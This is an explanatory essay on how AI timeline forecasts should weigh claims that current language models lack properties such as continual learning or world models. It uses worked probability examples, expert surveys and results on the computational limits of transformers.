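# How AI timeline forecasts should respond to claims that current architectures lack a needed property

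## Timeline forecasts and the claim that something is missing

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or influence. The broadest target in common use is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Other forecasters choose targets that are nearer or easier to define. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that can do almost everything. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a narrower milestone called the automated coder, which is an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. These events may be years apart, so a forecast for one can't be used as a forecast for another.

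A usable forecast spreads probability over many years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a median of 2030 for the automated coder in the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Anyone who thinks such a forecast is too early has to show how much probability should move from earlier years to later ones.

Critics usually argue that current systems lack something, such as the ability to learn on the job or a grasp of the physical world, and that continuing current growth trends will not help. Most forecasts extrapolate those trends, so the objection, if it holds, applies to the forecasting method as well as the predicted date.

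### How forecasters arrive at a date

The oldest quantitative method bases its forecasts on computing power, or compute, with the human brain as the benchmark. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and when machines would match it. In 1988 he predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated how much compute it would take to *train* something like a brain. She accounted for better algorithms by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from those algorithms. A company that uses four times as much compute with algorithms three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. The forecast date is the year in which projected effective compute passes the estimated requirement, and Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2050. Tom Davidson's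 Full Takeoff Model kept this kind of requirement and added the effect of AI automating AI research. It gave 2040 for AGI when Davidson built it. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Forecasts can also be based on benchmarks. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. The AI Futures Project fits a curve to these measurements, guesses what horizon an automated coder would need, and finds when the curve reaches it. It then adjusts for slower growth in compute and staff, and for AI speeding up research. The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo prefers one that grows faster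 than exponentially. When he swapped in a plain exponential and left his other settings alone, his forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Adding a shorter doubling time of about four months brought it forward to 2030. Kokotajlo is also unsure what horizon is required, and whether one month at 80% would be enough or it would take a hundred years.

Forecasters use judgement to account for whatever the curves leave out. Some of that judgement comes from surveys, which have not produced a consensus. A 2023 survey of AI academics put the median for AGI at 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20% to an intelligence explosion that yields AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.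 Modellers also use judgement to correct their own models. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, took a model output of late 2030 and moved his median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Forecasters tend to account for arguments about missing properties in the same way, with intuitive adjustments that are hard for anyone else to check. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists the question of whether current methods lack something important under "intuition informed by arguments".

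### How developers build and run a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Developers set the weights in two main stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the network, compare its predictions with what actually came next, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems or coding, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for this purpose, where a model learns to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel. *Coasean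 economics of agent swarms*, an August 2026 post on the Pathways AI blog, says that larger pretraining runs broaden what a model can handle, while reinforcement learning improves performance on long tasks and tasks with checkable answers. It adds that attempts to extend the gains from reinforcement learning to less checkable work have so far not had large benefits.

Then the company releases the model, and the weights normally stop changing. Whatever a user tells the model goes into its context, the text it processes while it works. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* compares the context to a separate window of text that disappears when the conversation ends. Developers work around this with software, called a harness or scaffold, that saves notes in text files and inserts the relevant ones into later contexts. This software can also let the model search the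 web or run code. It can be clumsy. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* complains that the memory feature of Claude, Anthropic's model, causes it to explain how a question about fruit flies bears on the user's job search. The notes don't alter the network, which changes only if someone trains it again.

The missing ability is often called continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without losing earlier abilities. The same post describes a hypothetical AI that has this ability, a remote worker whose weights update every night and who can remember and use a failure from 200 days ago.

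### Architecture, training method and system

Critics often say "architecture" when their complaint is about the training method or the whole system. The architecture is the structure of the neural network. In most current LLMs it is the transformer, a design from 2017 that lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions. The training method is how developers set the network's weights, through the data they choose, what they train the network to predict and what they reward. The system is the network plus its training method, memory, tools and the software that runs it.

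One complaint about LLMs, for example, is that they do not learn after release. This reflects how companies run the models rather than a limit of the transformer, since anyone who holds the weights can keep training them, though doing so cheaply and without damaging older skills is harder. In August 2026 Globes reported unconfirmed claims that Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had a model whose weights change while it reads a document. Even if the claims are right, they do not establish whether SSI needed a new architecture or a new way of training an old one.

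Yann LeCun's objection is harder to classify. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. According to *"Godfather of AI" Yann LeCun: Next-Generation AI Must Understand the Real World* (2026), from the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (Ifeng), he argued in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much less predictable. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has yet built a fully self-driving car. He proposes a world model, a system that learns physical regularities and predicts the results of its own actions. This requires different data and a different training target, but may or may not require a different network.

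The distinction matters because a limit at one level may not apply at another. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared text collections and architectures from 2019 to 2026 to see which explained more of the improvement in pretraining. They found that data explained more, mostly through better filtering and better synthetic text (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). This is one privately funded comparison of a single stage of training, but it suggests that even a proven limit in the transformer would leave a large source of past progress unaffected. The level also affects how long a fix takes. A company can change a harness in a software update, whereas a new architecture may mean training a large model from scratch.

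### The four premises

The missing-property claim is the claim that transformative AI needs a property which current systems lack and ordinary improvement will not supply. By itself this implies nothing about dates. To conclude "therefore much later", a critic needs four premises:

1. Transformative AI needs the property.
2. Current systems lack it.
3. Ordinary improvement, such as larger training runs, better data and steady refinement of known methods, will not supply it.
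4. Supplying it will take a long time.

If the first premise is false, AI could transform the world while still lacking the property. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful mathematical questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, accepts this, but in his view these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of open problems, without that ability. Kokotajlo similarly thinks much larger versions of current systems could plausibly automate most AI research without humanlike continual learning, partly because developers can pool what their deployed agents encounter.

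If the second premise is false, there is no missing property to wait for. But a forecaster should be slow to conclude this just because a laboratory has published a version of the property. AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives the example of self-play in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an essay from about 2023. The program AlphaZero became very strong at board games by playing against itself. Benson-Tilsen thinks children's play contains far more structure than that, so having a successful instance of self-play does not mean having most of its power.

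If the third premise fails, the gap is real but closes anyway, roughly on the schedule that trend forecasters had already assumed. Patel recalls asking Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about two years earlier why LLMs that knew so many fields could not connect that knowledge to make discoveries. By November 2026, Patel thought they were doing this in mathematics. Whether that counts as ordinary improvement is debatable. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists the 2024 technique of letting models reason at length before they answer among the landmark discoveries behind modern LLMs. Someone who classes it as a new idea can keep the third premise, but must concede that one such idea was found while the trends continued.

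The fourth premise can be false even if the other three are true, because a necessary idea may arrive soon. Alexander argues from the spacing of past breakthroughs that it could take only a few years.

The argument supports its conclusion only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). Rejecting the argument does not show that transformative AI is near, since chips or money could still run short. A forecaster who rejects it goes back to the distribution they held before hearing it.

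The more strictly a critic defines the property, the easier it is to show that current systems lack it and the harder it is to show that transformative AI needs it. For example, LLMs plainly don't learn from a few examples exactly as a human does, but it is much less clear that an AI must do this to run a factory or a research programme. The definition has to stay the same through all four steps, and in practice it often changes.

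### Who says what is missing

Patel made the case for continual learning in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, published on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025. In his best-known statement, from an interview on the same podcast in November 2025, Sutskever said that models generalise, or carry what they have learned over to new cases, far worse than people, and called this "a very fundamental thing". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules and variables.

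| Said to be missing | Who | The claim | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Dwarkesh Patel | Models do not get better at a job through doing it | November 2026: the gap remains, but superintelligence by 2030 (Patel) |
| World models | Yann LeCun | Predicting words does not teach a system how the physical world works | October 2026: the next breakthrough will not come from LLMs (Ifeng) |
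| Original ideas | Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Researchers probably lack some key ideas about intelligence, and LLMs do not rework their own concepts to fit new contexts | About 2023: median for AGI around 2075 |
| Generalisation | Ilya Sutskever | Models transfer what they learn much less well than people | November 2025; publicly silent on SSI's model in August 2026 (Globes) |
| Symbolic reasoning | Gary Marcus | Deep learning needs combining with something else | 2026, in Alexander's summary (Astral Codex Ten) |

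Only Benson-Tilsen attaches a distant date, and he says he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires. LeCun gives no date in his public remarks. In March 2026, The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quoted him as saying that LLMs would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". By June, in Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he allowed that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way", and said only that the hoped-for results would not come next year. In March he asserted the third premise outright, but his June remark is closer to a claim about speed, so a forecaster would adjust less in response to it.

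Patel's change of mind is the most instructive, because he shortened his timeline while still believing that models lack basic learning abilities. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In November he still held that the missing abilities make models less productive, remarking that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. His view of AI research had changed, however, and he now expects AI to automate it before anyone has given models those abilities.

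## Splitting a forecast by whether the missing property blocks progress

Someone who agreed with Patel about what models lack, but not about AI automating research anyway, would give a much later date than his. A forecast therefore has to separate two questions: how likely a missing property is to block progress, and how late transformative AI would arrive if it did. A forecaster can do this by making one forecast for each possibility and averaging them, weighted by how likely each possibility is:

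P(by year t) = (1 − b) × F_trend(t) + b × F_barrier(t)

P(by year t) is the overall probability that transformative AI has arrived by year t. The other terms are:

- **b** is the probability of the barrier case, in which someone must first find a new idea outside the usual pace of improvement. That leaves 1 − b for the trend case, in which current methods, improved at their usual pace, are enough.
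- **F_trend(t)** is the probability of arrival by year t if the trend case is true. It is below 1 because chips, money or political support could still run short.
- **F_barrier(t)** is the probability of arrival by year t if the barrier case is true. It is above 0 because researchers may find the idea and put it to use before then.

The formula follows from the law of total probability and holds as long as exactly one of the two cases is true.

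The probability that the property is needed, missing and beyond the reach of ordinary improvement is b, which covers three of the four premises. At 80% for each, b would be about 0.51 (0.8³). The remaining premise, that supplying the property will take a long time, determines F_barrier instead, which requires converting "a long time" into a probability for each year.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. A forecaster looks ten years ahead and gives transformative AI an 80% chance in the trend case, so F_trend = 0.80. In the barrier case the chance is 40%, so F_barrier = 0.40, which allows for the time needed both to find the missing idea and to build it into working systems. The forecaster thinks a barrier is possible but unlikely and sets b at 0.3:

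(0.7 × 0.80) + (0.3 × 0.40) = 0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68

Then the forecaster reads a persuasive essay on why language models can't learn on the job, and doubles b to 0.6:

(0.4 × 0.80) + (0.6 × 0.40) = 0.32 + 0.24 = 0.56

The forecaster now thinks a barrier is more likely than not, and the forecast has fallen by only 12 percentage points. The size of the fall is the change in b multiplied by the gap between the two cases:

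0.3 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.12

Even complete certainty that there is a barrier would only lower the forecast to 0.40. The same essay would lower the forecast by 3 points if the missing idea were likely to come quickly (F_barrier = 0.70), and by 21 points if F_barrier were 0.10. Critics mostly argue about b, by showing that current systems lack something. They rarely estimate the length of the delay, which matters at least as much in this example.

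### Why the late years move most

A single ten-year figure hides where the probability goes. Adding two more invented dates to the example shows it:

| Years from now | F_trend | F_barrier | Forecast with b = 0.3 | Forecast with b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.076 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The chance that transformative AI arrives within two years falls by only 2.4 points, because it was small to begin with. Most of the 12 points lost from the first decade come from between the second and tenth years. Half of the 12 points move to years 11 to 25, and the other half raise the chance of still having no transformative AI after 25 years from 11% to 17%.

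When b, the weight on the barrier case, doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the weight on the trend case falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The probability assigned to any period can therefore fall by at most about 43%. It can nearly double for the distant future, where nearly all the remaining probability comes from the barrier case.

The median moves modestly, from about 7.6 years away to about 9.1, if the forecast rises in a straight line between the second and tenth years. Reporting only this delay of a year and a half would leave out the much larger change in the chance of a very long wait.

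### Multiplying the required steps

Another approach is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this for a demanding target: AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, deployed at scale by 2043. It estimates the probability of ten steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. Two steps concern missing abilities: inventing the necessary algorithms (60%) and finding a way for AI to learn faster than humans (40%). The others are low running costs (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), enough chips and power (46%), and avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), delay caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depression (95%). The product of all ten is 0.4%.

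The case for the 40% figure rests on how people acquire skills, many of which take years of trial and error. The game-playing program AlphaZero could play 44 million games in nine hours because a computer can simulate a board game and work out who won. A car company can't do the same for driving, because its simulations are imperfect and real driving is slow and expensive.

Missing abilities nevertheless account for only a small part of the pessimism in the 0.4% forecast. The two steps that cover them multiply to 24%, but if both were certain, the forecast would still be only about 1.7%, because the steps for hardware, robotics and political events such as war lower it so much. The 0.4% is therefore weak evidence that AI lacks a crucial property.

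Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say such a chain would be unfair if it left out alternative routes or failed to adjust each probability for the success of the earlier steps, but they deny making either mistake. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover many designs and that they did adjust for dependence. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does and would also face a higher risk of war.

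A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* called the case "unnecessarily conjunctive". The commenter compared it to adding five random quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The total has a 50% chance of being above its own average, but requiring all five to be above average gives about 3% (1/2⁵), because it ignores cases where a high value makes up for a low one. AI development may work the same way, since very efficient algorithms could compensate for expensive chips. The commenter also rejected the learning step as a requirement, expecting AI to transform the world while remaining much worse than humans at learning quickly. Dropping that step alone would raise the forecast from 0.4% to 1%.

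Sanders replied that the comparison with random quantities does not apply because the chain multiplies conditional probabilities. That is a fair answer to the objection about dependence, provided people can estimate such probabilities well. It is a weaker answer to the point about alternative routes, because including an unnecessary step makes the result too low even when its probability is conditional. Sanders also said that the learning step is closely tied to when AGI arrives. If someone developed it in 2038, only about four years would be left to train it on nearly every human task. He was open to raising the 40%.

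Chains also make it hard to see what a forecaster believes about the barrier. The 60% for algorithms could come from an 80% chance that a new idea is needed and a 50% chance of finding it by 2043, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. It could also come from a 40% chance that a new idea is needed and nobody will find it by then. These two views give the same probability for 2043 but different ones for every later year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think transformative AGI is fairly likely by 2100, so their pessimism is mainly about the date.

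### Adjusting a model by judgement

Lifland and Kokotajlo each explained how they had adjusted their model's results in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in December 2025. Their colleague Brendan Halstead published his first forecast in August 2026, when all three also updated the model. All the figures in this table are for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | Model's result | After adjustment |
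|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median late 2030; 90% by 2062 | Median mid-2032; 90% by 2085 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Median 2029 | Median 2030, with more probability on both very early and very late dates |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Several methods gave similar dates | One month earlier, and slightly more confident |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 70% by January 2030; nearly 90% by January 2035 | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 |

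Lifland's December adjustment moved his median by about a year and a half, but it moved the date by which he was 90% confident by 23 years. A possible barrier would produce the same pattern. However, he made the adjustment to allow for model error and scarce training data, and he gave the same reasons again in August. Someone who saw only his final numbers could easily mistake them for a response to critics of LLMs.

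Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, since AI had overcome so many supposed limits in the previous decade. He made an exception for continual learning and data efficiency (how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill level). He would not have been very surprised if AI had come only a small fraction of the way to human level in either. But he also thought both could be only a few years away, and that AI research might not need them. In terms of the formula, he gave b some weight but kept F_barrier close to F_trend, so the concern had little effect on his forecast.

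His 6% chance of no AGI by 2050 can be used to check this roughly. That 6% includes every case where a barrier delays AGI past 2050, so b multiplied by the chance that a barrier causes such a delay can be at most 0.06. If his b was 0.3, he must have thought AGI had at least an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 even if there was a barrier. A critic who finds this too optimistic can dispute the 80% figure.

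Kokotajlo also had reasons to consider earlier dates, from intuition and some private information, and later ones, from general caution and a suspicion that the recent acceleration in benchmarks came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies could not sustain. He settled on a delay of one year. By August he had dropped the delay, because three ways of estimating what an automated coder requires gave nearly the same date. His forecast was one month earlier than the model's because events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the speed of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, and that pace would put the automated coder in mid-2027.

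Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its figures to account for factors it might have left out. One was that progress in coding could come to depend on how well AI systems judge evidence and follow their developers' intentions, which may improve more slowly than technical skill. As counterevidence, he cited early results suggesting that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched human experts at judging which research was worth doing, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

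Halstead's cut of nearly ten points for January 2035 could reflect very different beliefs. A 20% chance of a barrier that still leaves a 40% chance of an automated coder by then would produce a cut of about that size, and so would an 11% chance of a barrier that rules one out until after that date. These beliefs could give quite different forecasts for the years after 2035. An intuitive adjustment doesn't separate them, so a reader can't tell which input to change when new evidence comes in.

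In August, all three forecasters assumed that AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. In December, the group had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for such delays, so a comparison of the August and December figures also partly reflects this change of assumption.

### Starting with a broad distribution

Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have "broad timelines" instead of trying to decide whether short or long ones are right. His main reason is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must believe they see the matter more clearly than many equally capable people, and they will often be wrong.

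Ord also points out that individual forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is well known for expecting AI soon. In the distribution Ord discusses, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of his distribution, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

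*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for about half of the total variation in a large panel's forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. This supports the claim that one person's uncertainty is too narrow a guide, because a single expert's distribution, however broad, leaves out the disagreement.

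Ord suggests that averaging the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable approach. This uses the same arithmetic as the two-case formula, with people in place of cases. The average is a sensible starting point for someone who has not studied the arguments, but it gives little guidance on how to respond to a new argument.

Critics' objections have already influenced the experts and are part of the reason the experts disagree, so a forecaster who adopts their broad distribution has already allowed for those objections to some extent. If the forecaster then reads LeCun and moves another ten points towards later dates, they have counted his argument twice. In the worked example, 0.68 already includes a 30% chance of a barrier, so it should change only if there is reason to think 30% is too low.

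### Weighting several models

Forecasters can also assign weights to whole models. The research organisation Epoch AI did this in a literature review of forecasts available in 2022. It asked its staff how trustworthy they found each of five models and averaged the answers. Cotra's compute-based report received a weight of 0.50, and Davidson's earlier "semi-informative priors" model, which treats past AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimates how soon one should succeed, received 0.28. The other three models shared the remaining 0.22.

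| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's compute-based model | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Weighted average of all five models | 8% | 27% | 54% |

The models nearly agree about 2030 but differ widely about 2100, much as the trend and barrier cases do. Epoch suggests that models like Cotra's extrapolate inputs that researchers already understand, while the long tails in models based on broad historical rates mostly correspond to futures close to the barrier case, where transformative AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

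Using the weight on those historical models as b would still be a mistake. The models give low probabilities partly because they leave out detailed evidence about recent progress, so a forecaster may distrust them and still take the possibility of a barrier seriously. Staff opinions also varied widely. One person gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.83 and the semi-informative priors 0.08, while another gave them 0.42 and 0.50. The figures are also old now, so they are mainly useful for illustrating the method.

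Epoch warns that the averaging method affects the results even more than the weights do. It took an ordinary average of the models' probabilities. For forecasts based on people's judgement, it converted each probability into odds and took their geometric average, multiplying the odds together and taking a root. If two equally weighted forecasts give 99% and 50% for transformative AI arriving by some distant year, the ordinary average is about 75% and the geometric average of the odds gives about 91%. The chance that it has still not arrived is therefore about 25% or 9%, depending on the method. The ordinary average is correct for F_trend and F_barrier, because exactly one of the two cases is true and each has a stated probability. The geometric method would shrink the late tail, where a missing property matters most.

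### What expert panels have been asked

A forecaster who doesn't want to set b alone might look for it in a survey. The largest regular one is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

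The strict definition of AGI required a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates also assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Quoting 2050 as the experts' median without this condition overstates their confidence.

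The panel may be too cautious. Its experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had added an Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a reason not to treat the panel's AGI dates as a neutral baseline, although one result on one benchmark does not show that they are wrong.

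LEAP has asked panellists about missing abilities, but their answers do not yield b. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), panellists predicted what share of the experts would agree, by the end of 2030, that particular weaknesses were serious cognitive limitations of the best AI systems. An expert could call something a serious limitation and still expect AI to transform the world without fixing it, as Patel does. The question is also about what experts will believe, which may differ from what is true. The institute revised its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after critics found an error connected with a similarly worded question, which was framed around what panellists would later conclude.

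The written explanations in that survey address the disagreement over b more directly. Panellists estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, and the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Most of those with high forecasts thought gradual improvements to LLMs would be enough, especially in combination with specialised tools and human mathematicians. Those with low forecasts often said that current methods could not do it, and several called for "entirely new architectures". If Patel is right that AI systems have since solved one of these problems, the barrier the second group described did not exist, at least for that target.

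For *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about what stands between current systems and AI that could automate most cognitive work. Some thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, and most agreed that current systems' failure to produce original scientific insights was a major shortcoming. But AISI mainly chose people who expect larger LLMs to be sufficient, because it wanted to study barriers in the relatively near future. The proportion who saw a need for new ideas would therefore be a poor estimate of b.

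LEAP's 2026 survey also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is closer to the right question, but the institute's summary doesn't include the answers. Even a full list of blocking factors would give only some of the inputs to the formula. A panel would have to ask each expert how likely it is that AI needs a new idea outside ordinary improvement, and then for two sets of dates, one for each case.

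## Testing whether current systems lack the property

No survey gives a value for b, so a forecaster has to estimate it from the premises behind it. One premise is that current systems lack the property. Critics support this premise with mathematical proofs about the architecture, arguments about what a training method can teach, or measurements of how far models fall short of people. Even when such an argument is correct, it may establish much less than a forecaster needs.

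### A proof about the transformer

A transformer processes every position in its input at the same time, through a fixed number of layers. One trip through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token (a word or word fragment). A longer input adds parallel work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps in each pass stays the same.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer can only do fairly shallow computation, under one assumption about precision. The assumption is that the numbers inside the network have just enough precision to record positions in the input, so their length in bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. Such a transformer can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial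 in the input length, such as n² or n³. Each gate checks whether at least, or at most, a given number of its inputs are 1. Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output, so a circuit of fixed depth takes a fixed number of sequential steps.

Tracking a series of swaps shows where the trouble starts. Five objects, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and a model has to work out where A ends up:

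| Positions swapped | Order afterwards | Position of A |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | B C A E D | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | B C E A D | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | C B E A D | 4 |

The order of the swaps matters. If the second swap came first, A would end in position 2 instead of position 3.

A network can handle five swaps in one pass. It can also handle longer series by working in parallel, combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. A series of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, and one of about a million takes twenty. But each doubling of the series adds a round, and the network has a fixed number of layers. A mathematical shortcut avoids the extra rounds for four or fewer objects, but complexity theorists widely conjecture that no such shortcut exists for five objects.

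*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that swaps of neighbouring objects, like those in the table, are enough to make the five-object task this hard. The task is a popular test case because, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, any other problem in the class NC¹ can be turned into it. That class includes following any machine with a fixed set of internal states. The limit on swap-tracking therefore depends on the unproven conjecture that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that their negative results concern exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, so a real transformer may solve short cases easily.

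Now suppose the model writes down the new order after every swap, as in the table. Each pass only has to read the latest order and apply the next swap, which is the same small job at the thousandth swap as at the first. The 2022 proof did not cover this procedure, and its authors noted that a model which reads its own earlier output falls outside their setup. A year later Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such written steps add:

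| Steps written before answering, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any task that a machine with a fixed set of internal states can do |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so swap-tracking falls in the third row. The gains in the last two rows assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that draws information from other positions) and a small change to the standard network design. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also found that about n steps are enough for the five-object case. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no cap on the number of steps can simulate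 any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked when a transformer that learns from short written solutions will also get longer ones right. They found that, under an idealised model of learning with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking positions, this can be guaranteed only for problems in TC⁰, so the old limit applies again, now to what a transformer reliably learns.

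Kraus and colleagues also got around this limitation by changing how the model writes its steps. They gave each position its own label and recorded each change as an old value and a new one. With labels alone, small networks trained on problems up to length 30 could track rearrangements of five objects at about 1.7 times that length. Using both methods worked even better. Labels also helped three existing LLMs that saw them only in prompt examples. The general proof needs an unlimited supply of labels, but a finite set could be enough for a real model because its context is limited. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear how to write real-world problems in this format.

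A system that can run code has an easier way out, because it can write a short program that applies the swaps in order.

If the conjecture holds, a forecaster can therefore be confident that a transformer answering in one pass cannot track arbitrarily long series of swaps. But the theorem covers only a single pass, and the forecast concerns systems that reason at length, use tools and call the network many times, so this proof alone should barely change b. Tracking a million swaps in writing does take about a million steps, but a forecaster can include those steps in a compute forecast without assuming that anyone needs a new idea.

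### An argument from the training method

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a network can't learn how to keep learning by imitating something that keeps learning. He uses "real" continual learning to mean the kind that AlphaZero does over a million games against itself, or that a person does over twenty years in a new career. Such a learner can start from nothing, build new knowledge on old, and discover things that nobody has shown it. Byrnes thinks discussions of LLMs focus too much on models losing track of information, which longer contexts and better notes might fix, and too little on their failure to build new knowledge.

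Byrnes's main example is a deep Q-network, a type of program from 2013 that learns Atari games by trial and error. He imagines training a transformer to predict the moves of one such network as it improves over a million rounds of the game Breakout. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes says it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves, though the original network would. The original improves because code keeps changing its weights. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes using only its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input.

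Byrnes accepts that a perfect imitator would succeed. He compares the transformer with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible program and would need an impossibly powerful computer:

| | Solomonoff induction | A transformer trained to predict the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates it can choose from | Every algorithm a computer could run | Whatever a trained transformer can compute in a forward pass |
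| What it is trying to match | The real deep Q-network, including its weight updates | The same |
| Where it ends up in the limit | The deep Q-network itself | The trained transformer that comes closest |

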